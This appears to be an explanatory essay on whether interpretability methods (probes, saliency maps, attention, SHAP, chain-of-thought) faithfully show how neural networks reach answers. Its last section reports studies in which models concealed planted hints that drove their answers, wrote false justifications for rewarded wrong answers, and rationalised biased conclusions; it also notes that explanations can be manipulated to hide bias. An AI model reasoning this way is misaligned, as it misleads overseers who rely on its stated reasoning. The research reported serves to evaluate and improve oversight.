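In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the photographs. The analysis tested many spots separately and didn't correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests of noise produce about 500 false positives.

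*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same problem and that it is harder to get rid of there. The paper demonstrates this on BERT, an older language model, with all its trained weights replaced by random ones. When the random network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict the sentiment better than chance. Other researchers have obtained convincing heat maps and sparse-autoencoder features from random networks.

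Correcting for the number of tests would remove the chance correlations but not the probe's success, because the information is present in the network. Random weights scramble the numbers that represent each word without erasing the differences between words, so a probe trained on labelled reviews can still learn which patterns go with praise. The probe finds information that was already in the input rather than anything the network has computed.

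The paper's remedy is to run the same method on many random copies of the network and see how often they do as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks tried)

A small p means that random networks rarely match the trained one. The smallest possible p is about 0.01 with 100 random networks and just below 0.05 with 20.

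This control changed the results of familiar probing experiments. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random versions of the network at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed only in the middle layers. Another experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations. The researchers kept the trained numbers for each word and randomised only the layers above them. Predictions from the word numbers alone had an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the numbers passed through the random layers. Predictions from the trained network's final layers were clearly better than those from the random ones, which suggests that the trained layers add some geographical structure.

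A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, as the paper says of parts of speech. Passing shows that the layer gained something from training, but the network may not use it. What the test measures also depends on the control. Randomising everything tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the word numbers and randomising the rest tests what the later layers add.

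### Changing internal states

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and watch the output. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies this test to written reasoning. The researchers identify concepts that are active both when a model answers directly and when it reasons in writing first. They subtract those concepts from the model's internal state during the direct answer and measure how far the answer's probability falls. They treat a large fall as evidence that the shared concepts support the answer, and a fall near zero as a possible sign that the written reasoning is a rationalisation.

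A small fall can mislead for the same reason that deleting "superb" can. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers disabled some of a network's attention components and later components partly made up for the loss. A large fall can also mislead. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The sudden change disturbs other circuits, so its effect overstates what the region itself contributes. Subtracting a concept from a network's internal state may also make that state as unnatural as a sentence with missing words.

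Some tests instead change a model's weights to make it unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning, then check whether its answer changes. Sun cites later work in which unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text also changed the scores substantially, so a changed answer may be a side effect of the unlearning.

Hu and colleagues also distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. Removing the Texas features from Claude 3.5 Haiku could have shown only that they mattered to the answer "Austin". Swapping them for California features gave stronger evidence because it tested a specific prediction about what they do.

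Combining interventions can show how parts depend on each other. In one experiment with mice, researchers silenced a brain region involved in planning movements. When they silenced it in one half of the brain, the planning activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced it in both halves, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to respond. Either half could maintain the plan and restore the other's activity. If the researchers had silenced only one half at a time, they might have concluded that neither was needed.

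### Treating explanations as estimates

Comparing trained networks with random ones is only part of what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes. The paper wants researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate, which they infer from limited data and test against rivals. They would state which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measure error. The score of an explanation is then

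average error = average, over the chosen questions, of the gap between the network's answer and the explanation's answer

How faithful the lender's income rule appears depends heavily on the test questions. If they cover only ordinary applicants, the rule is wrong 5% of the time. If half are instead about what the model would decide after a change of postcode, where the rule is wrong 95% of the time, its average error rises to 50%.

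Sometimes several explanations fit a network's outputs equally well. The paper gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. "Only A matters", "only B matters" and "both matter" all reproduce its outputs exactly. Choosing the simplest doesn't help, because the first two are equally simple. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, and "only B matters" wrongly predicts 0. Doing the same to B rules out "only A matters". In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations, so the paper recommends reporting all those that remain tied instead of picking one.

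The paper also asks researchers to report how much error remains and how far the result varies with different data, random seeds and analysis choices. Many of these checks take little extra compute, since researchers can reuse stored activations. Researchers could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but readers would be able to see the choice. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them.

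Hu and colleagues also draw on neuroscience, but they focus more on what each kind of evidence allows a researcher to claim. After a successful probe, they ask for an intervention to show that the network uses the information the probe found, and then for more specific interventions to show what a component does and how the components work together. They also treat the choice to study neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis that later results may overturn. For example, separately trained sparse autoencoders can find different individual features in the same broader region of activation space.

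The two proposals catch different mistakes. Hu and colleagues warn that every result depends on how researchers measure it, but they set out no statistical test, so a study could follow their principles and still start from a probe result that a random network would match. Comparing the result with random networks would catch that error, but it would miss a probe that finds information the network learned and never uses. To check for that, Hu and colleagues would have the researcher change that information and see whether the output changes as predicted.

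## Do scores and highlights show which inputs the network used?

Since at least 2018, researchers have applied both of these checks, comparison with random networks and deliberate changes, to feature attribution. The results depend a good deal on how each method computes its scores.

### Gradients and Shapley values

A gradient saliency map scores each pixel by how sharply the network's output responds to a tiny change in it:

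score of pixel i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Here S is the network's score for a class such as "bird", and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises S by 0.03, the gradient for that pixel is about 3. For a linear model such as 2x₁ + 5x₂, the gradients are the weights, 2 and 5, and they describe the model's response to any change. A deep network's gradients differ from one image to the next, so a map of them is reliable only for small changes to the image it was computed from.

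An important pixel can also have a gradient close to zero, because small changes to the image barely affect the network's output when its confidence is already high. Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, often a black image, and fading in the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers. GradCAM computes gradients for a late layer that keeps only a rough layout of the image, so its map is coarser.

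Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP starts from the model's average output, adds the inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. The order matters, so it averages over every possible order. With two inputs, A and B:

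score of A = ½ × [v(A) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

where v is the model's expected output for someone who knows only the inputs in brackets.

Take an approved applicant from the earlier lender example, who earns over £30,000 and lives in a favoured postcode. The lender approves 60% of all applicants, 96% of those with high incomes (575 of 600) and 100% of those with favoured postcodes. In percentage points:

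| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 96 − 60 = 36 | 100 − 96 = 4 |
| Postcode first | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | 18 | 22 |

The scores add up to 40, the gap between the average applicant and this one. The lender's model doesn't use income, but income still gets nearly half the total because a high income makes a favoured postcode likely. The scores correctly describe what each fact reveals about the decision but misrepresent which facts the model uses.

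Exact SHAP scores are hard to compute because the number of combinations doubles with every input and passes a million at 20 inputs. One common shortcut treats the inputs as independent and fills in a missing postcode from a random applicant, regardless of that person's income. Income alone then predicts the average, 60%, so income scores 0 and postcode 40, which is right for this model. But the shortcut relies on the model's output for unusual combinations. Only 25 of the lender's 1,000 applicants had a high income and an unfavoured postcode, and a network trained on so few examples could give almost any output for that combination.

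Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among methods that explain an output by adding up one score per input, only Shapley values have three properties. The scores add up to the output, missing inputs get zero, and an input's score never falls when a change to the model makes that input contribute more. These properties are good reasons to divide up an output this way, but they don't establish that someone can use an input's share to predict what would happen if the input changed.

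### Heat maps from networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back, and recomputed the heat maps at each stage. They used a large photograph classifier and smaller networks for handwritten digits and items of clothing. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

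They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new images. A map that reflects a real connection between images and labels should look different for a network that never learned such a connection.

The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. Randomizing the weights barely changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation or from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM. Shuffling the labels did change the Guided Backpropagation maps, but they still highlighted parts of a digit that a viewer would find plausible.

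After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, became unrelated to the originals almost immediately. The outline remains visible because the method multiplies by the input. On a digit with a black background, every background pixel gets a score of zero whatever the network has learned, so the digit's shape always shows.

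Many of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explained why this happens in a one-layer network. A pixel's gradient depends on which nearby units are active. The same units are active across a patch of plain sky, so the gradient is uniform there, but the pattern of active units changes at the edge of a wing, and the gradient changes with it. Edges therefore stand out even when the weights are random. They also trace the object that a person would give as the reason for the label, so a viewer who expects the network to have used the bird sees the bird's outline and takes it as confirmation.

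*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. On images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The earlier finding against Guided Backpropagation is therefore less general than it first seemed. The warning against judging maps by eye still applies, and passing the test is only weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight pixels the network didn't use.

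### The dispute over attention

The network computes attention weights itself, so reading them requires no separate method, but they can rank words very differently from gradients. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared the attention on each word with its gradient and with the effect of deleting it, using an older type of language network that mixes information from several words into each position. The average rank correlation with gradients, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. It rose to about 0.65 on both in simpler networks that process each word separately, which suggests that the mixing causes most of the disagreement.

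Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for different attention weights that gave nearly the same output. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but weights that emphasised "was" gave the same output, 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. There were exceptions, such as a network that detected diabetes in hospital records. Changing its attention weights often changed the output, probably because a few words were decisive.

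Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the network would never have produced those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for weights separately for each text, bypassing the component that computes attention, which made alternatives easy to find. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only one possible. On two of the datasets, both of news topics, networks with equal attention on every word did about as well as ordinary ones, so results on those datasets were weak evidence about attention either way.

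They instead trained complete new networks to copy the original's outputs while attending to different words. The copies matched the outputs, though their attention couldn't move as far from the original as Jain and Wallace's searches had suggested. They then gave each set of attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On the diabetes task, the simpler model scored 0.75 out of 1 with the original network's attention, 0.50 with the copy's and 0.40 with equal weights. On another medical task, the copy's attention worked as well as the original's.

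Jain and Wallace's search shows that an output doesn't determine a unique set of attention weights, but it doesn't show that the original network ignored "waste". Wiegreffe and Pinter's simpler model shows that attention carries useful information about which words matter for the task, but like a successful probe, it doesn't show whether the original network's answer depended on them. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that the trained copies also had to reproduce the original's mistakes, which probably pushed them towards similar attention. Without knowing what the plausible explanations are for a dataset, nobody can tell whether a copy with different attention has found a misleading explanation or a second good one.

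There are similar reasons for caution with later language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a model told not to use a particular word. Among the cases where most failures occurred, average attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied. Attention on "Do not" was 0.006 in both. Attention shows where information can flow from, but in this experiment it didn't distinguish the cases where the model complied from those where it failed.

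### When a score is no better than a guess

A refused applicant who has only the attribution score for income may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the model's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that, for a large family of attribution methods, the score may be useless for answering this question.

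The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores always satisfy

sum of all scores = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

where f is the model, x is the input and the baseline is one or more reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich. Whatever behaviour near x the user is asking about, the class must include models that behave that way near x and follow simple straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this. Finally, at least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of x.

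Under these assumptions, take any two behaviours near x, such as rising and falling, and any rule for telling them apart from the score. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The two terms are the success rates the rule can guarantee for rising models and for falling models. A coin toss guarantees ½ for each, so no rule based on the score can guarantee more than a coin toss.

An example with one input shows how this happens. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 0.75, and compare two models:

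f(x) = x

g(x) = 4x(1 − x)

f and g both output 0 at the baseline and 0.75 at the input, so a complete method must give the input a score of +0.75 in both cases. But if the input rises to 0.80, f rises to 0.80 and g falls to 0.64. Reading the positive score as "more of this raises the output" is correct for f but not for g.

The score depends on the difference between the model's values at x and at the baseline, while the question is about the slope at x. A model's value at the baseline can change without affecting its behaviour near x, so the score can be anything. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because a model can depend on only one of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some evaluations measure faithfulness by whether the scores add up correctly. Complete methods pass that test automatically, as they do for both f and g.

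A score of zero can mislead in the same way. At x = 1, g is back to 0, so its score is 0, even though its slope there is −4. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on measured survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the scores alone.

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which give the correct answers to this question, 1 for f and −2 for g. They fail for larger changes in x. At x = 0.25, the gradient of g is +2, but increasing x to 0.9 lowers the output from 0.75 to 0.36.

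The theorem concerns guarantees across all the models in a class, so it doesn't show whether SHAP misleads people about the networks they actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tables of data, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the researchers tested single pixels, and people who read heat maps usually care about whole regions.

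### Asking the model directly

For f and g, the obvious solution is to run each model at 0.80 and look. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this in general: state the question precisely, then query the model until the answer is clear. They also calculate how many queries it takes to detect whether a model is sensitive to an input. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in one input can move the output by 1%. Their formula gives a detection rate of

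1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ

after n random queries, with no false alarms. Five queries are enough for 92%. The number grows exponentially when several inputs can change together, and ten pixels need roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%.

One query with a higher income would have been enough to rule out income as the reason the lender refused the applicant. Oh reads the theorem as support for methods designed around a particular task. That is a fair reading, but it gives up on a general-purpose score that a user can consult for any question. Such methods also require access to the model, which applicants rarely have.

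People can also exploit the gap between scores and behaviour to mislead others. Adebayo and colleagues cite attacks that manipulated saliency maps, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained copies show that a network's apparent reasons can change while its predictions stay the same. A company that controls both a model and its explanations could make a biased decision look innocent. It is safer for an auditor to choose the test inputs and run the model than to rely on heat maps the company supplies.

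### Do newer methods do better?

Part of the difficulty comes from the data, and a better formula won't remove it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) computed SHAP scores for models trained on 77 public datasets, then retrained the models with a different random seed. The input ranked most important changed in 68% of the datasets. The scores may have been right both times, because when two inputs carry nearly the same information, one training run can produce a model that relies on the first and the next run a model that relies on the second. This doesn't matter to someone explaining one particular model, but it could badly mislead a scientist who reads the ranking as a fact about the world. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make individual scores fail, even for very simple functions, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead.

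For language models, some newer methods score better than older ones on deletion tests. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) follows influence from the prompt through the words a model has already written. (Its graphs connect words, whereas those of Lindsey and colleagues connect internal features.) On two sets of questions, with two models of about 8 billion parameters, this method beat the older scoring in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The result is encouraging, but it relies on deletion tests and shares their weaknesses. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that one existing test could favour a method because its scores left more of the text in place. The paper corrects this by making every method keep the same expected amount of text.

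Scoring features inside the network hasn't solved the problem either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) calculated SHAP scores for 116 sparse-autoencoder features and compared them with the effects of changing those features. The correlation between the size of a score and the size of the effect was 0.26 in one version of the experiment and 0.28 in the other. The scores did not reliably indicate the direction of the effect.

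These results fit the view, which Adebayo put forward in the workshop talk *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, that explanations of large networks are consistently unfaithful when the networks are trained in the ordinary way. If so, the remedy would be to change the training. Madsen and colleagues describe models trained on texts with some words masked out, so that texts with missing words resemble their training data. This makes deletion tests more trustworthy, and software can then search for the highlight that scores best.

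Madsen and colleagues also describe training two models together, one to choose the highlights and one to make the prediction. This can go wrong because the models can develop a code. In a hypothetical example, the first model might highlight the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The predictor would then get the right answer from the highlight's position, so the highlighted word wouldn't explain the prediction.

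Other researchers use heat maps as a training signal. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains image classifiers so that when an image is rotated, for example, the evidence in the heat map moves with it. The paper acknowledges that this is valid only if the maps are already faithful. The title of *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) points to a related risk. Training can make a heat map more plausible by moving it onto the object in the picture, without making the network rely on that object.

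The most ambitious attempt is *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by Adebayo and others at the company Guide Labs. Its model, Steerling-8B, learned to fill in masked words throughout training, so it has learned how to respond when a position carries no information. Its benchmark scores were on average within about 10% of those of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The extra component that represents concepts makes up 4% of its parameters, and the loss in performance did not grow as the models got larger.

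This largely removes the objection that deletion produces inputs the model has never seen. It doesn't help with reviews like the one that contained both "superb" and "a triumph". The model sums over concepts only after an ordinary transformer has processed the words, so researchers still have to test how the words led to those concepts.

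## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A chain of thought can affect the answer that follows it, whereas a heat map has no effect on the network it describes. Written reasoning therefore has a better chance of being faithful than a rationale the model writes after answering. But the answer may not have come from the reasoning, and the reasoning may omit things that influenced the answer.

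### Two paths from the question to the answer

A language model writes one token at a time and computes each new token from all the text before it. By the time it answers, that text includes both the prompt and the reasoning. Suppose someone asks what 17 pens cost at £3 each with £5 off the total. The model writes "17 × 3 = 51, and 51 − 5 = 46" and answers "£46". It may have taken the 46 from its reasoning, worked it out again from the prompt, or combined the two. Information can reach the answer along two paths:

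prompt → reasoning → answer

prompt → answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call the direct path a shortcut and require three things of faithful reasoning. Writing P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer:

- Sufficient: H(A | C) is low. Someone who saw only the reasoning would have little uncertainty about the answer.
- Complete: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Someone who already had the reasoning would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt.
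- Necessary: changing C changes A.

The working for the pens is sufficient, since it ends in 46. If the model would still answer £46 after someone changed the working to end in 56, the working isn't necessary. Suppose the user adds "I think it's £40", and the model writes the same correct working but answers £40. The working is then incomplete, because only the user's suggestion in the prompt explains the answer.

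Reasoning can meet all three requirements and still leave out the cause of the answer. If the user's guess led the model to write "51 − 11 = 40", the answer would follow from the reasoning, but a reader would see only a mistake and wouldn't know that the guess had caused it. This seems to happen in practice. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) cites work by Zaman and Srivastava in which hints that the model never mentioned still influenced its answer through the written reasoning.

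Cutting the written reasoning short is one way to test how much the answer depends on it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) does this after each sentence and asks the model for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer halfway through, the second half probably didn't contribute. But text written after the model has reached its answer can still be accurate. For example, a model might compute £46 immediately and then correctly describe how it did so.

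### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning omits influences on their answers by adding cues to prompts and checking whether the reasoning mentioned them. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the cues included attributing an answer to an authority figure and arranging the worked examples in a prompt so that the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern. These cues systematically influenced the models' answers on a set of difficult tasks, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

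In April 2025 Anthropic published *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, which applies the idea to models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers compared a model's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Where the hint had affected the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it:

disclosure rate = hint-influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all hint-influenced answers

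The hints came in six types. One was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, another was an answer hidden in made-up metadata, and a third was a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, along with the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that omitted the hints was on average much longer than reasoning that mentioned them, so the models weren't leaving the hints out to save space.

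Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also disclose its use of hints more often. The disclosure rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer.

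These rates depend heavily on the model and the hint. Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights, using the same six types of hint on 498 questions. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The developer and the training method predicted the rate better than model size did. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

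Disclosure rates also depend on the scoring method. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. Young also reports that a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user, but a keyword in the reasoning may only repeat the prompt, and a final answer is usually shorter, with less room to mention the hint. Still, a user who sees only the final answer will miss most of the mentions.

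When a model changes its answer after being given a hint, that doesn't prove the hint caused the change. Angdembay and colleagues gave models the correct answer as a hint on problems the models had just got wrong, and kept the cases where a model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. When the researchers ran these problems again with no hint, the models solved 59% of them, so some of the switches may have been chance. Young reduced this problem by using a setting that makes a model's output much less random.

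### Asking the question in reverse

Most real questions contain no planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting any. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", each in a separate conversation. One answer should be yes and the other no.

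Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example they give, its reasoning was that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might find it convincing.

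The full test had 4,834 pairs, with ten answers to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across similar questions, its answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5%.
- Its mistakes on the pair went in the same direction as that lean.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate among the 15 leading models, at 13.49%. DeepSeek R1's rate was 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84% without extended thinking and 0.04%, or two pairs, with it.

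In some of these pairs, the written reasoning may still be faithful. Rewording a question might change which facts the model recalls, and the model might then reach its answer by reasoning from the wrong facts, just as it writes. In about half of the flagged pairs (the median across models was 52%), the model cited different facts for the two versions but used the same line of argument. In another 18%, it cited the same facts and changed only the argument, which a difference in recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that probes could partly detect the lean towards yes or no in a model's activations before it had written any reasoning. They consider this preliminary evidence that the model starts with a bias and then writes an argument to fit it.

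The lowest rates are too small to compare with much confidence, because Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the questions are still ambiguous, several times R1's rate. Removing ambiguous questions has already changed the rates a lot. They ran from 3.2% to 19.6% in earlier versions of the study.

### Why the two tests give such different pictures

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to mention a hint in 75% of the cases where it used one, but only 0.04% of its question pairs counted as unfaithful in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the denominators. The hint test divides by the number of answers the hint changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues divide by every pair in the dataset, including the many where no bias affected the answer. If a hint changes a model's answer to 100 out of 1,000 questions and the model mentions it 25 times, the unfaithful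 answers make up 75% of the influenced answers but 7.5% of all answers.

A hint is also a stronger cause than a slight lean towards "no", because it supplies a complete answer that can easily override what the model would otherwise have said. The lean matters mainly when the model is unsure of the facts. A model that knows them or checks them while reasoning will usually get both versions right.

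The paired test can also miss omissions that don't produce a contradiction. A model would pass if it recalled both latitudes and answered both questions correctly, even if its written reasoning had little to do with how it reached either answer. Arcuschin and colleagues say that this kind of consistency is necessary for faithful reasoning but not sufficient, so 0.04% is not an estimate of how often Claude's reasoning misdescribes its computation. Anthropic's 75% isn't one either, since it applies only to answers that a planted hint had influenced.

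### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Someone who reads a long chain of thought will naturally look for the step that decided the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured which steps do. They stopped a model's reasoning at each step and had it continue from there 50 times, counting how often it reached its original final answer:

importance of a step = chance of reaching that answer after the step − chance before it

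Two sentences in a model's reasoning can look equally important but have different effects on its answer. In one response to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again, which did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, because this time it found a wrong sign.

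Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could pick out the important steps by reading the text. The results may not carry over to human readers. The reader models judged solutions to mathematics problems by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, in which only about 2% of steps changed the chance by a meaningful amount. Readers with no special training did better than random guessing but far worse than the measurements would allow. Other readers were trained on thousands of measured steps. Among the 0.5% of steps that these readers rated most important, 55–60% were important when the final answer was wrong, but only 8–16% when it was right.

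The result may have been better for wrong answers partly because the decisive step was easier to spot. It was often the last step, where the model stated an answer that its reasoning hadn't been building towards. For right answers, even readers trained for the task missed most of the steps at which the model became more likely to answer correctly.

A low importance score doesn't mean that the model could have done without the step. The score measures how much a step changes the model's chance of success, and few steps in reliable reasoning change it much. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression correctly every time. Each intermediate result may be essential to the calculation, but none changes the chance of success, which was already close to 100%.

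Measuring whether reasoning steps change the likely verdict can add to the planted-hint test. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge 100 stories in which most people thought the story's author was in the wrong, with and without a cue suggesting the opposite. The model judged the author not to be in the wrong 37% of the time without the cue and 95% of the time with it. At least one reasoning step changed the likely verdict in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% with it. With the cue, the verdict was usually settled before the reasoning began, even in responses that later mentioned the cue.

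### Detecting unfaithful reasoning in wrong answers

If readers can't reliably find the steps that mattered, they might still be able to tell that a whole chain of thought is unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues tested this using a collection of responses from four models that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 | 14% |
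| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Of the 340 unfaithful responses, 233 (69%) had wrong answers. A detector can therefore appear to recognise unfaithful reasoning when it mostly recognises wrong answers. To rule this out, Angdembay and colleagues scored the detectors separately on right and wrong answers. The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfaithful response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing scores 0.5.

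A language model prompted to judge the responses scored 0.83 on right answers and 0.68 on wrong ones. Several automatic measures did better than guessing on right answers, but none clearly did so on wrong ones. Some of this pattern may come from the labels, because the people who wrote them probably knew which answers were wrong and may have been quicker to call the reasoning behind those answers unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues also used only one judge with one prompt. Even so, detection was weakest on wrong answers, which is discouraging for someone who reads the reasoning to find out why a model made a mistake.

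One common measure of faithfulness deletes each step of the reasoning in turn and averages the change in the probability of the final answer, on the assumption that a faithful answer depends on its steps. On correct answers it scored 0.33, so reversing its results would have made it more accurate. Angdembay and colleagues think this happens because a model that really solved the problem can work out a missing step again, while a model that could reach its answer only through the argument it wrote cannot.

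Jia and colleagues found a similar reversal. They compared a model that mentioned hints in 89.4% of the relevant cases with one that did so in 54.3%. The second model's reasoning scored as more necessary to its answers on a measure based on hiding the whole chain of thought. Measures of the answer's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt and the reasoning ranked the two models as expected.

### When the task can't be done without the reasoning

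A common reply to the hint results is that the models didn't need to reason, because they could copy answer C from the hint. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, and that on harder tasks a model might have to mention its real reasons. Emmons and colleagues made a related argument in 2025, which Du and colleagues summarise as the claim that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

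A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can carry out while producing one token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down some intermediate results and use them later, so a reader can see at least part of the computation. Consistent with this, Du and colleagues found that responses to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one step that changed the likely answer, while responses to easier school mathematics problems did so less often.

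The reply concerns tasks that the model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and a hard question is not necessarily such a task. It is therefore consistent with Anthropic's finding that models disclosed their use of hints less often on harder questions. A model can copy a hint as easily on a hard question as on an easy one, and the hint is more useful when the question is hard.

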